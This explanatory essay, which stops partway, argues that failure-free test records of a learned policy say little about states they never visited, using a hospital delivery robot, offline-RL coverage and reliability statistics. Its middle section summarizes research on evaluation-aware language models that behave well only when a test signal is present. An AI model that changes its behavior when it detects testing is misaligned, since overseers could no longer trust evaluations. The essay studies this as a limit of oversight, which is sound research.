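# Why behavioral evidence about a learned policy covers only the states it visited

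## What a reviewer sees when approving a policy or a plan

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation a system might encounter. A thermostat's policy is short enough to write on a label. A learned policy comes from training, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the actions they produce score well. The finished rule exists only as those numbers. Game-playing programs, some driving systems and the language models that write software run on learned policies.

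Before a system with a learned policy is put to use, someone usually has to approve it, perhaps a safety officer or a regulator. The approver has mostly behavioral evidence, meaning records of what the system did, without inspection of its internals. An older way of directing machines gives the approver a written plan of the form "if this is observed, do that". Some AI safety researchers think this difference matters a great deal, because a record of good behavior covers only the situations in it, whereas a reader can check a plan case by case before anything happens. How widely that argument applies depends on details that are easiest to see in a very small example.

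### A delivery robot with 32 states

A hypothetical hospital robot carries meals and linen. Its sensors report whether the door ahead is open, the corridor is occupied, the lift is working, the battery is low, and the fire alarm is sounding. These five yes-or-no conditions combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. A state is everything about a situation that can affect what the system does next. The robot has no memory and no other sensors, so each combination is one state. In each state it takes one of three actions: proceed, wait, or stop and call a member of staff.

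The robot's policy assigns one of those actions to each of the 32 states. Planning researchers write a policy as a function from states to actions. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) uses this definition and defines a path as an alternating sequence of states and actions. A run of the delivery robot is the path of one delivery. For example, the robot might wait while a door is closed and everything else is normal, proceed when the door opens, and continue until it reaches the ward. Some policies give probabilities over actions, but this one always gives the same action for the same state.

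The hospital reviews 200 runs. In every run the meals arrived, the robot hit nothing, and nobody had to step in. Over these runs the robot passed through 12 different states, called the visited states. The alarm never sounded, and the 12 are all but four of the 16 alarm-free states. The record therefore lacks 20 states, which are the four in which the lift is out of order and the battery is low with no alarm, and all 16 in which the alarm sounds. Coverage is how far the states in a record include those that will arise in use, and how often.

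The trained robot still has an action for each of the 20 unvisited states, because its network returns an output for any values of its five inputs. Each of these actions is an implicit branch, which the parameters determine but nobody has written down.

It helps to see how arbitrary an implicit branch can be. Suppose the alarm was silent during training as well as during the review. Each unit in the network's first layer adds up the five inputs, each multiplied by its own weight:

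w₁·door + w₂·corridor + w₃·lift + w₄·battery + w₅·alarm

The alarm input was 0 throughout, so the last term is 0 whatever the value of w₅. Ordinary gradient training corrects each of these weights in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the correction to w₅ is always zero. Unless the engineers added something else that changes the weights, w₅ keeps the random value it had before training. When the first alarm sounds, the input becomes 1 and the random w₅ in each sum affects the result. The robot may stop, or it may drive into a doorway full of people. The 200 clean runs are equally consistent with both outcomes, since w₅ had no effect on any of them.

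### The same robot with a written plan

A fixed list of steps would not do as a plan for this robot. Dana Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting*, makes the point with a harbor example whose steps are unload, park, deliver: parking can turn out in several ways, and the list has no instruction for what to do next in each. An explicit branching plan does, because it pairs each provided case with an action. Here is one for the delivery robot, which takes the first line that applies:

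1. If the fire alarm is sounding, stop and call.
2. If the lift is working, the door is open and the corridor is clear, proceed.
3. If the lift is working, the battery is not low, and the door is closed or the corridor is occupied, wait.
4. In every other case, stop and call.

Line 4 is the default branch, the instruction for every case the plan does not name. The four lines cover 16, 2, 3 and 11 states respectively, for a total of 32. A reviewer can check that sum by hand and can also see that the order of the lines matters. If lines 1 and 2 were swapped, the robot would carry on through a fire alarm in the two states with a working lift, an open door and a clear corridor.

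The two kinds of reviewer come away able to answer different questions.

| Question | Reviewer with the 200 runs | Reviewer with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| What does the robot do at a closed door on an ordinary day? | It waits, as it did every time | Wait (line 3) |
| What does it do if the alarm sounds while the corridor is full? | No answer | Stop and call (line 1) |
| What if the lift is out and the battery is low? | No direct answer; the record has each condition, never both | Stop and call (line 4) |
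| Can it get through a doorway without hitting the frame? | It did, throughout | No answer |
| How often is the corridor occupied? | An estimate for the period of the review | No answer |

The last two rows are easy to forget. The plan contains the word "proceed" but nothing about wheels, so a reviewer learns what the robot is supposed to do and still has to check whether the robot does it. Plans can also omit cases, rest on false assumptions, or be too long for a reviewer to follow.

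A reviewer can still find problems by reading. Under line 1, for example, a robot that stops when the alarm sounds may stop in an exit. Real hospitals have faced this problem. UNC Health Care's *The TUG Robots Are Coming* (2018) introduced staff to delivery robots that open doors and call lifts, as the hospital prepared to expand its fleet from 2 to 18. Under its emergency instructions, the robots count as carts, so when the fire alarm goes off, staff must make sure the robots are out of exit passageways and not blocking corridors or doorways. Line 1 therefore depends on somebody answering the call, and a reviewer can raise that concern from reading alone, well before a fire.

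California requires this kind of desk review. The state's hospital building regulator, OSHPD, set out its policy in *Automated Guided Vehicle Systems (AGVS)* (2020), which covers autonomous mobile robots as well as vehicles that follow marked tracks. The hospital must submit a plan of operational functions for approval, and *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals* (Timmins, 2023) describes what the plan must cover. Much of the list concerns states that carts would probably never visit in a few hundred ordinary deliveries. The hospital has to show how it will program carts to go to a holding room during a fire alarm, whether a cart already in a lift stays there or leaves, and how a cart stops travelling if the fire is inside it. A cart must not be able to open a fire door where a smoke detector has gone off. The regulator requires this information before the carts go into use, and the hospital could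 not get it from a log of successful meal deliveries.

Robotics has standard formats for plans of this sort. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) describes behavior trees, diagrams whose leaves are either conditions to test or actions to take. The controller repeatedly visits the tree from the root. An "and" node runs its children in order and stops at the first failure, while an "or" node runs them in order until one succeeds or is still running. The delivery robot's plan becomes an "or" node over its four lines. The textbook's example is a service robot that carries parts from a stockroom to a machine, and the text notes that the tree still needs extra nodes for the case where the robot's gripper is already holding something else. This gap is visible because the tree lists every condition it tests.

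UC San Diego's *This System Helps Robots Better Navigate Emergency Rooms* describes a navigation system with a learned policy, the Safety Critical Deep Q-Network, which steers robots around clusters of fast-moving clinicians in an emergency department. A deep Q-network is a neural network that learns from rewards how to score each available action. Its weights encode rules about crowding that an engineer might otherwise have written as branches in code.

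### The argument in four premises

The case for preferring the plan runs as follows.

1. A record of runs fixes a policy's actions only at the states the runs visited.
2. A learned policy's actions at all other states follow from its parameters, and there is no text in which a reviewer could read them.
3. In use, the system will reach states outside the record.
4. An explicit plan contains a written instruction for every case it provides for, and a default branch extends it to the rest.

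Anyone who approves a learned policy on its record is also approving actions nobody has examined, whereas someone who approves a plan after reading all of it has at least seen all its instructions. How much a reviewer can infer from the record about the unexamined actions remains open. The strong view is that the policy's behavior is no evidence of what it would do in states it has not visited. The moderate view is that it is little evidence without further assumptions, such as that the policy treats similar states alike.

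Premise 1 is close to a definition, but it is too generous for a policy that chooses its actions probabilistically. If such a policy waits on all ten visits to a state, that doesn't show it always waits there, because a policy that proceeds one time in twenty would wait ten times in a row about 60 percent of the time.

Premise 2 holds only for systems with too many states to tabulate. With 32 states, an engineer could run the network on every one and give the reviewer a complete table of outputs, which would make the learned policy as readable as the plan. A robot with 40 yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 trillion states, and at a thousand queries a second, building the table would take roughly 35 years. A language model's state is all the text and tool output in its context, and nobody is going to enumerate every possibility. The premise also depends on researchers being unable to read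 the branches directly from the parameters. In the foreword to Ghallab and colleagues' textbook, Michela Milano describes human understanding of large neural models as very limited, but this reflects the tools of the time and could stop being true.

Premise 3 is a factual claim about each deployment. It holds for the hospital robot, since hospitals have fire alarms. In Schmalz and Jain's setting, an action can have several possible outcomes, and a policy is safe from a given state only if no path that could follow reaches a failure. To verify that, a checker must at least examine every state the policy could reach. An alarm can start after any action the robot takes, so the policy could reach all the alarm states, even though none appeared in the 200 runs.

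A testing method from Jain and colleagues (2025) searches a learned policy for paths that end in failure, then works out which states along each path were still safe. A fault is a point where a safe course was available but the policy's action could lead to a state from which no policy can guarantee safety. Finding faults this way takes more than reading a log, because the tester needs a model of what each action can lead to and must be able to run the policy in states the tester chooses.

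A hospital could also make premise 3 false for the worst cases by installing a switch that cuts the robot's power whenever the alarm sounds. The learned policy would then never act in an alarm state. But the switch is itself a written branch ("if the alarm is sounding, cut the power"), so the hospital's assurance about alarms would come from a one-line plan.

The strong and moderate forms differ in how they treat the 20 unvisited states. In four of them, the alarm is silent, the lift is out and the battery is low. The record includes a broken lift and a low battery separately, and a reviewer who saw the robot stop and call in both situations could reasonably expect it to do the same when they coincide. That prediction could be wrong, since networks can respond oddly to combinations, but it is better than a guess. In the other 16 states, an input that stayed constant throughout the record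 changes, and the weights attached to it may still be random values that training never adjusted. The strong form treats the two groups the same because the robot visited neither. Under the moderate form, the reviewer can conclude that the record provides some evidence about the four states and almost none about the 16, but must state the assumption behind that conclusion. This makes the moderate form more believable but harder to apply, because somebody has to defend the assumption.

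### Drexler's open agency model

The contrast between hidden and written plans comes largely from Eric Drexler's early 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model*. Drexler argued against a picture that had long dominated discussion of AI risk, in which one powerful system pursues its goals by itself. This "unitary agent" both makes the plan and carries it out. The plan stays inside the system, "possibly uninterpretable and in effect secret", and people find out about it by watching what the system does.

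In Drexler's alternative, people prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models produce a variety of plans, most of which are discarded. Other systems compare and criticize the candidates, separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and independent monitors report on progress so that people can revise the plan. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025) explicitly has humans choose among the plans while competing AI advisers point out problems, and adds that sensible plans include plans for their own revision. The same very capable model could fill all of these roles, because the arrangement depends on passing a written plan between them and on somebody being able to reject it before anyone acts.

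The four premises above are not Drexler's, and his essay, which is about keeping control of very capable systems, contains no argument about visited and unvisited states. It describes the arrangement in which that argument matters in practice, where a plan exists outside the system that made it and is compared with rival plans and approved in advance. Drexler's later summary, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, lists "distributional shift" among the real risks that remain. The term, more often distribution shift, means a difference between how often states occur in training or testing and how often they occur in use. Drexler regards it as an engineering and governance problem.

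A footnote in the 2023 essay is more cautious than the main text about whether people can read the plans. The components that carry out a plan must be able to interpret it, but Drexler writes only that plans "(with caveats) may also be interpretable by humans". He adds that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the reviewer responsible for recognizing a bad explanation.

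One commenter on Drexler's essay objected that a unitary agent could also write out its plan, and that a written plan is not by itself evidence that the plan isn't deceptive. To get that evidence, the commenter wanted researchers to examine the network's internal activity while it produced the plan. The first point seems right, and it narrows the claim, because the benefit comes from having a written plan and holding the system to it, however many systems are involved. Another commenter argued that reviewers have little influence if they only choose among proposals. A plan for an advanced task runs to kilobytes at least, and reviewers could not read more than, say, four billion of them. Choosing one out of four billion conveys 32 bits, or four bytes, of information about what the reviewers want, so nearly everything in the approved plan would still come from the model that wrote it. The commenter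 suggested that repeated feedback would give reviewers more influence than selection.

Drexler also concedes that for narrow tasks unitary agents "may be both efficient and unproblematic", with board games and driving as the examples. One person does these tasks by making fast decisions, whereas building a factory or developing a drug already involves many people and requires a written plan anyway. The delivery robot's task is like driving in this respect. Nobody could approve each turn of a steering wheel in advance, so the concession is reasonable about efficiency, but it does less to show that such policies are unproblematic. A narrow, fast task can still have an enormous number of states, and a driving policy's record, like the robot's, doesn't cover the states it never visited.

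## What a finite record of behavior can logically establish

In the best case, the delivery robot's log contains no errors and the robot followed the written plan in all 12 states it visited. It proceeded in two, waited in three, and stopped and called in seven. This record establishes 12 of the robot's 32 actions, but a short proof shows that it does not, by itself, establish any of the other 20.

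### Same choices, same record

Call the robot's policy π. Let π′ be a policy that picks the same action as π in all 12 visited states and a different one somewhere else, for instance by driving on when the fire alarm sounds. The probability that a policy produces a particular run is a product of simple factors:

P(run) = P(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Here s₀ is the first state, π(a₀|s₀) is the probability that the policy picks the recorded action there, and P(s₁|s₀,a₀) is the probability that the hospital then produces the recorded next state. Replacing π with π′ changes none of these factors, because the hospital's factors depend only on states and actions, and the policy's factors involve only visited states, where π and π′ agree. Both policies therefore give the 200 runs exactly the same probability. Any test of the record, whether a pass mark, a statistic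 or an expert's reading of the log, uses only the record, so its result must be the same whichever policy produced it.

The proof applies only to the record the hospital has already collected. If testing continues and an alarm goes off, π and π′ may act differently, and the reviewer may be able to tell them apart. Until then, by Bayes' rule, the log doesn't change the odds between them. Anyone who thinks π is more likely than π′ after reading the log already thought so before reading it, for reasons outside the log.

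With three possible actions in each of 20 unvisited states, 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 deterministic policies fit the same 12 observed choices. Only 81 of them stop and call in all 16 alarm states, and about 99.8 percent proceed in at least one.

Those figures are counts, not probabilities, since nobody thinks training picks a policy uniformly at random. In any unvisited state, exactly a third of the compatible policies (1,162,261,467 of them) take each action. If every compatible policy were equally likely, each action would therefore have a probability of one third, however many other states the robot visited. The strong view, that behavior is no evidence at all about unvisited states, would then be correct. That view therefore depends on treating every compatible policy as equally likely, which is a fairly poor assumption about training.

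### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is observed before a certain date and is green, or if it is not observed before that date and is blue. Suppose the date is still to come. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and is therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same observations but imply different colors for emeralds first observed from that date on. The policies π and π′ are related in the same way, with the alarm in place of the date.

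Which hypothesis looks simple depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Grue seems contrived because its definition includes a date, but Goodman defined "bleen" the other way round and pointed out that someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need a date to define green. This dependence on vocabulary is a problem for reviewers who rely on simplicity.

Saul Kripke's version, from a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, uses arithmetic. "Quus" gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If a person has only ever added numbers below 57, their record fits both rules, even though for 68 and 57 plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke asked whether any fact about the person, even a fact about their mind, makes it true that they meant plus. That is harder than the reviewer's question, which has an answer the reviewer doesn't know, because the robot's parameters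 already determine what it will do when the alarm sounds.

### The same result for tests of language models

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) works out the argument for language models. In the paper, a reviewer wants to know whether a model is aligned, which roughly means that it would follow the intended norms in every possible conversation.

An evaluation regime is a fixed testing procedure, such as a benchmark or a round of attacks by testers, that covers only a finite set of conversations. A hypothesis about the model specifies what it would do in all conversations, including those outside that set. Two hypotheses are behaviorally equivalent under a regime if they give every possible set of test results the same probability. A hypothesis is verifiable only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it.

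Santos-Grueiro then adds an ingredient that the robot lacks, a signal that correlates with whether a test is under way. It could be a stock phrase in the instructions, or just the formatting. A model counts as evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on such a signal. This is a broad definition. It includes a model that breaks when familiar formatting disappears, as well as one that behaves well because it has worked out that someone is testing it. (How far deployed models recognize tests is a matter of measurement, and comes later.)

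The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees behavior only on a finite set of conversations.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some on which the model's behavior depends on the signal.
3. At least two hypotheses agree throughout the tested set and diverge outside it.

Those two hypotheses are therefore behaviorally equivalent, and no test within the regime can identify which is true. The proof uses the product from the robot example, averaged over the signal's possible values.

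The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from assumption 3. If two hypotheses agree on everything the tests can reach, the tests can't separate them. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, and the difficult question is whether any divergent hypothesis is plausible for a model that somebody actually trained. The result doesn't depend on evaluation awareness, since it also holds for the robot, which has no notion of a test.

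If a model can recognize tests, further testing can stop adding evidence about how it behaves in use. For a language model, a request with a test-like preamble and the same request without it are two different states. A tester could try a million new requests, all with the preamble, and never visit a state that arises in use.

In a small simulation, Santos-Grueiro shows how much a policy's failure rate can differ between testing and deployment. An agent has to cross a bridge over lava on a 10-by-10 grid. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but appear only half the time in deployment. One policy avoids the lava regardless. Another takes the safe path when it detects dense guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the policies failed 0.009 and 0.008 percent of the time, a difference no statistical test could detect. In deployment,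 the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48.381 percent, so the second must have failed nearly every time the guardrails were missing. Because Santos-Grueiro designed the second policy by hand, the simulation doesn't show how often training would produce such a gap.

The same paper derives a limit on how much the signal can matter:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

V is the largest difference between the probability of a set of actions in tests and its probability in use, taken over all sets of actions. I is the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, so it measures how much the observations reveal about being tested. If I is zero, V must also be zero, meaning that the model's overall behavior is the same in tests and in use. This is a good reason to make tests look like ordinary work.

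The limit applies only to averages. Suppose the alarm sounds in 0.1 percent of the delivery robot's observations in use but never in testing, and everything else matches. The information is then about 0.00035 nats (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms), and the formula allows a difference of 2.6 percentage points. A robot that mishandles every alarm changes its overall action frequencies by at most 0.1 points, which is well within the limit.

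Santos-Grueiro does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result. Behavioral tests still find concrete failures and filter out incompetent systems, and passing them does not imply that a model is deceptive. Benchmarks can be sound measures of the conversations they cover, but it is an error to extrapolate from those conversations to all the others. Santos-Grueiro also allows that severely restricting the possible policies, for example to linear ones, might make identification possible again, and that records of a model's internal activations might distinguish hypotheses that its outputs cannot.

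### Choices do not reveal the goal either

A reviewer might try to infer the robot's goal from the record, then use that goal to predict what the robot would do in states it never visited. Methods for inverse reinforcement learning attempt this inference. They start from the assumption that an agent acts optimally and work backwards from its behavior to a reward function, which gives each state a number for how much the agent gains by reaching it.

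Behavior does not uniquely determine the reward function behind it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this well-known ambiguity into two parts. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change what the agent does in any environment. A reward function that is the same everywhere also fits any behavior, because it makes every action equally good. The paper calls this representational unidentifiability, and no experiment removes it.

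Experimental unidentifiability is the damaging kind, because the rival reward functions differ in substance but lead to the same behavior in the environment where the agent was observed. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, also has some value and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. Both explanations fit the agent's choice in every square of the maze. Observing the agent in a maze with different walls shows that y does have value, and a further arrangement shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

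This goes beyond the result about policies, because the observer in the example sees the agent's whole policy and still can't recover the goal. Likewise, a complete table of the delivery robot's 32 actions wouldn't be enough to identify its goal. A log establishes even less, since it records the robot's actions only in the states it visited. Any reward function that fits some way of filling in the actions for the other states remains possible.

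Amin and Singh's remedy is to change the environment and observe the agent again. They prove that if an experimenter can choose where each action leads, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and worst, then offers it gambles between those two to place the other states on the scale between them. For 32 states and a precision of one percent, this takes about 17 experiments.

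They call such an experimenter unrealistic, and also tested a weaker one who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square was worth 10 points and five were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some square's value by more than 5 points on average. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity. It adds that even when a human acts alongside the machine, the reward can't be identified if they share only one environment.

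All of this assumes that the agent acts optimally and keeps the same reward function from maze to maze, and a trained network may do neither. The positive result is still useful to a hospital, because it shows that a few well-chosen changes to the agent's surroundings can reveal more than another thousand ordinary deliveries.

### Coverage as a ratio

Engineers who train policies from old logs have a number for how badly a log can miss. In offline reinforcement learning, a program has to learn from a fixed set of recorded decisions and can't try anything new. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the concentrability coefficient of a target policy, the policy an engineer would like to learn or assess, as

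C = the largest value of d(s,a) / μ(s,a) over all states s and actions a.

Here d(s,a) is how often the target policy would visit state s and take action a there, with later steps counting for less, and μ(s,a) is how often that pair occurs in the data. The following example uses invented figures for the delivery robot.

| State and action | Share in use | Share in log | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door closed, all else normal: wait | 10% | 12.5% | 0.8 |
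| Battery low, corridor occupied: stop and call | 2% | 0.5% | 4 |
| Fire alarm sounding: stop and call | 0.1% | 0% | infinite |

C is the largest ratio, so a single missing row makes it infinite however good the others are.

When C is finite, it affects how much data learning requires. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyze an algorithm that penalizes actions that have little data. Unless the log already follows the best policy very closely, the upper bound on the learned policy's shortfall from the best one shrinks roughly as √(C/N), where N is the number of records. If C is four times as large, keeping the same bound takes about four times as many records. For one-step decisions, their bound has another term for states in which the log never shows the best action.

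When C is infinite, that guarantee no longer holds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that no algorithm is then guaranteed to do better than the policy that produced the log. One of its examples is a long tree of choices in which only one path leads to the reward. A log that misses the end of that path contains no information about which first choice leads to the reward.

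A learner has to estimate the value of actions nobody tried, and because it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. Rawat simulated a shop pricing perishable stock, with 500 recorded episodes as training data. A method with no protection against this error earned 24.7 percent of the best possible return. Methods that restrained estimates for poorly supported actions earned about 92 percent, and imitating the recorded decisions earned 96.8 percent, since those decisions were already good.

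The ratio needs care when applied to approval instead of training, because a missing row hides different information in each case. An engineer doing offline learning can run the candidate policy on any state to see what it would do, but the log doesn't show the outcome of that action if the row is missing. The hospital's reviewer doesn't even know what the robot would do. The policy in the log and the target policy also usually differ in offline learning, but the hospital reviews and later uses the same robot, so the ratios differ from 1 only because the review period differed from later use.

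The two gaps also have to be filled in different ways. Suppose an engineer sets the five inputs by hand to "alarm sounding, corridor full" and the output is "wait". The reviewer now knows the action without needing a real fire, but not whether a waiting robot would block the exit. To learn that, the hospital needs to run a drill, use a simulator or reason about the width of the corridor. The written plan has the same limit, as the blocked exit under line 1 showed.

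### The reply from generalization

Counting the policies compatible with a record doesn't settle what can be inferred from it, as the success of machine learning shows. An image classifier learns from a finite set of photographs and then labels new ones well, even though an astronomical number of rules fit the training photographs and get everything else wrong. Evidently training favors some kinds of rule heavily over others, and a reviewer who knows which kinds can discard most of the 3.5 billion policies before looking at any alarms. This is the best reply to the argument from visited states, and it defeats the strong view.

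The reply has good theory behind it. If a shop knows that demand varies smoothly with price, a sale at $40 also gives it information about demand at $41, as Rawat explains. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) discusses video games in which the number of possible screen images is enormous but a few underlying game situations determine what happens next. The best coverage that any data could achieve then depends on the number of situations, not the number of images. A robot with a camera might benefit in the same way, if a million pictures of a busy corridor all amount to "corridor occupied". But that result is about the structure of the world, so a reviewer would still need some reason to think that this particular network groups the pictures by those underlying situations.

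With only five sensors, we can calculate exactly how much a smoothness assumption narrows the set of possible policies. Call two states neighbors if they differ in only one condition. Suppose that when an unvisited state has visited neighbors, and the robot took the same action in all of them, the robot also takes that action in the unvisited state. This assumption settles 15 of the 20 unvisited states and leaves five open, which reduces the number of possible policies from 3.5 billion to 3⁵ = 243.

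Three of the settled states have no alarm, a broken lift and a low battery. Under the assumption, the robot stops and calls in all three states, as the plan orders. The other 12 are alarm states. Each has exactly one visited neighbor, the same state with the alarm silent, so the assumption implies that the robot acts as it would without the alarm. All 243 remaining policies keep driving during a fire alarm when the lift is working, the door is open and the corridor is clear, so a reviewer who believed the assumption would have to reject the robot.

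We cannot test the assumption on this record by hiding each visited state in turn and predicting its action from its visited neighbors, because in all 12 cases those neighbors disagree with one another and the assumption makes no prediction. A looser version, which predicts the most common action among the neighbors, gets five states right and four wrong, and ties on three. Even a perfect score would not show whether the assumption holds for the alarm, because no two visited states differ in whether it is sounding.

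A finite record can establish much more if the class of policies is restricted. Suppose the robot's network has a single layer, which gives each action a score equal to a constant plus a weighted sum of the five inputs, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. Each action's score then depends on only six unknown numbers. A reviewer who could read the scores would need only six well-chosen states to work out what the robot does in all 32. For a robot with 40 conditions, the reviewer would need 41 states to work out all 1.1 trillion.

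The 12 observed choices are consistent with a network of this kind. A reviewer who assumes such a network and sees only actions can determine what the robot would do in three of the four unvisited alarm-free states. The record shows that a low battery lowers the score for waiting relative to stopping, and that a broken lift lowers the score for proceeding relative to stopping. In a weighted sum, each effect is the same size in every state, so the robot must stop when the battery is low, the lift is broken, and either the door is closed or the corridor is occupied. If the door is open and the corridor is clear, it might still proceed.

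None of this establishes what the robot would do in the alarm states. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, sets out the relevant condition, feature coverage, which requires the data to vary in every direction the model can use. When it holds and the model class is right, ordinary supervised learning needs only a manageable amount of data. The robot's record fails this condition because the alarm input was always 0. A network that gives the alarm a large enough weight in the score for "proceed" will proceed in all 16 alarm states, while one that puts that weight in the score for "stop and call" will stop in all 16. Both networks produce the same 12 recorded choices, so the record would not identify the robot's policy even under the restriction to linear policies that Santos-Grueiro mentions. Che reports that in offline learning generally, strong assumptions about the model do not guarantee efficient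 learning if the data lack coverage.

Appealing to simplicity is worse, because the simpler policy here is the dangerous one. Many training programs include a penalty that shrinks weights that contribute nothing. It would shrink the alarm's weights towards zero, so the robot would ignore the alarm. That policy fits the record perfectly and has one fewer condition than the written plan.

Goodman's point about vocabulary also applies to how the sensor is coded. If the engineer had coded the alarm sensor so that 1 meant silence, its input would have been 1 throughout training, and training would have adjusted its weights. The first alarm would then change the input to 0 and remove those weights from every sum. A coding convention that nobody thought about could therefore change how the robot acts in a fire, even with the same hospital and the same 12 choices.

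Santos-Grueiro answers the simplicity objection with a small language model that learned, through ordinary fine-tuning, to switch behavior on an explicit cue. This shows that training can produce such a policy when the examples require it, but not that it would without such examples.

So a reviewer who relies on generalization needs evidence from outside the record, perhaps from the training data, the design of the network, or experience with similar robots. That evidence may well be good enough for the four alarm-free states.

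It would be quicker to test the robot's response to the alarm directly. One trial with the alarm on, the lift working, the door open and the corridor clear would test the smoothness assumption, and if the robot stopped, the result would rule out all 243 policies. The hospital could run this trial in a few minutes with a test alarm. The untested condition is easy to find because the robot has only five inputs, and anyone can check the list to see which one never changed. When the input is a camera image or a page of text, the condition that never varied may be one that nobody has thought to name.

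## How much failure-free testing supports, and for which situations

Random sampling can put a likely upper limit on how often a policy fails, even when the failures come from conditions nobody thought to test. If the hospital's test runs are sampled at random from the same mix of situations as later use, a hazard that ruins one delivery in ten will almost certainly turn up in 200 runs. This reasoning requires the mix to stay the same, but it requires no assumption about how the network treats similar states. The result is an average over all runs, so it may reveal little about any one state.

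### The rule of three

Suppose the robot fails in a fraction p of its runs, independently from run to run. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, a reviewer can reject, at 95 percent confidence, any p for which a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For the robot's 200 runs, the limit is about 1.5 percent. The 95 percent means that a robot that fails more often than this would complete all 200 runs without failing less than one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular robot's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the reviewer had reason to believe before the test.

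Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that an observer with no prior view who sees t hours without a failure should expect an even chance of another t hours without one. By the same reasoning, after 200 deliveries without a failure, there is an even chance that the next 200 will all succeed, but only about a 2 percent chance that the next 10,000 will. A reviewer with good independent reasons to trust the robot could expect more, but most of the added confidence would come from those reasons. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing starts.

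Now suppose the fire alarm sounds during one run in 1,000. The chance that 200 runs include no alarm is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 0.82, so the hospital's review would probably not include one. In 10,000 runs of ordinary use, the robot would meet about ten alarms. If it blocked a corridor during every one, its overall failure rate would be 0.1 percent, so the 1.5 percent limit would still be correct.

An average failure rate counts a late lunch and a blocked exit equally, so the reviewer has to ask what kinds of failure could still occur at a rate below the limit. Alarms occur naturally in about one delivery in 1,000, so the hospital would need about 3,000 deliveries for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. To show that the robot fails in less than 1 percent of alarm runs, the hospital would need about 300 alarm runs without a failure, which would take about 300,000 deliveries.

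Independence between runs also matters. If all 200 runs took place on two quiet Sundays, the hospital has a lot of evidence about those two days but little about how the policy behaves on a Monday.

### When use differs from testing

The mix of situations rarely stays the same. To see how much a change can matter, sort the runs into kinds according to the conditions the robot meets, and suppose that within each kind it fails equally often in testing and in use. Let t(k) be the share of test runs that belong to kind k, u(k) the share in use, and f(k) the failure rate for that kind. The failure rate in use is the sum of u(k) × f(k) over all kinds. If no kind that testing can produce is more than C times as common in use as in testing, then u(k) is at most C × t(k), and so:

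failure rate in use ≤ C × failure rate in testing + U

U is the share of runs in use that belong to kinds testing could never produce. C is the largest ratio of a kind's frequency in use to its frequency in testing. It is like the concentrability coefficient, but it excludes the kinds counted in U, which would make it infinite.

With C = 20 and U = 0, a 1.5 percent limit on the failure rate in testing becomes a 30 percent limit in use. The failure rate can actually reach that limit. Suppose the robot always fails when the lift is out and the battery is low, and that this combination comes up in 1.5 percent of runs during the trial. There is about a 5 percent chance that none of 200 trial runs would include it. The lift then gets older and the hospital adds a night round that drains the battery, so the combination comes up in 30 percent of runs and the robot fails in all of those.

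This is the worst case, in which every failure belongs to the kind of run that became more common. If the robot fails equally often in every kind of run, changing the mix does not affect the overall failure rate. A reviewer can also get a tighter bound than the general one by sorting the record by kind of run. If 60 of the 200 runs took place at night and all succeeded, the rule of three limits the failure rate at night to about 5 percent, however many deliveries the hospital later moves to the night.

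There is no such help for an uncovered state. Suppose a contractor had disconnected the alarm for the whole trial. No value of C then applies to alarm runs, and all of them fall into U. If an alarm sounds in one run in 1,000, according to the hospital's fire log, the overall failure rate is still at most about 1.6 percent, but the tests give no limit below 100 percent for the alarm runs. If nobody knows how often an uncovered situation will arise, U could have any value, so the tests put no limit on the overall rate either, and more tests of the same sort can't determine U.

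Littlewood and Strigini were pessimistic about applying reliability figures from one environment to another. They called it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and wrote that engineers did not know how to describe the stress an environment puts on software well enough to relate two environments. The bound above does relate them, if someone can justify a value for C. Good logs can provide that justification for a robot with five sensors, but it is much harder to find for a language model whose users keep asking new kinds of questions.

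### Errors that lead to new states

A policy can change the mix even when the hospital does not, because each action affects which state comes next.

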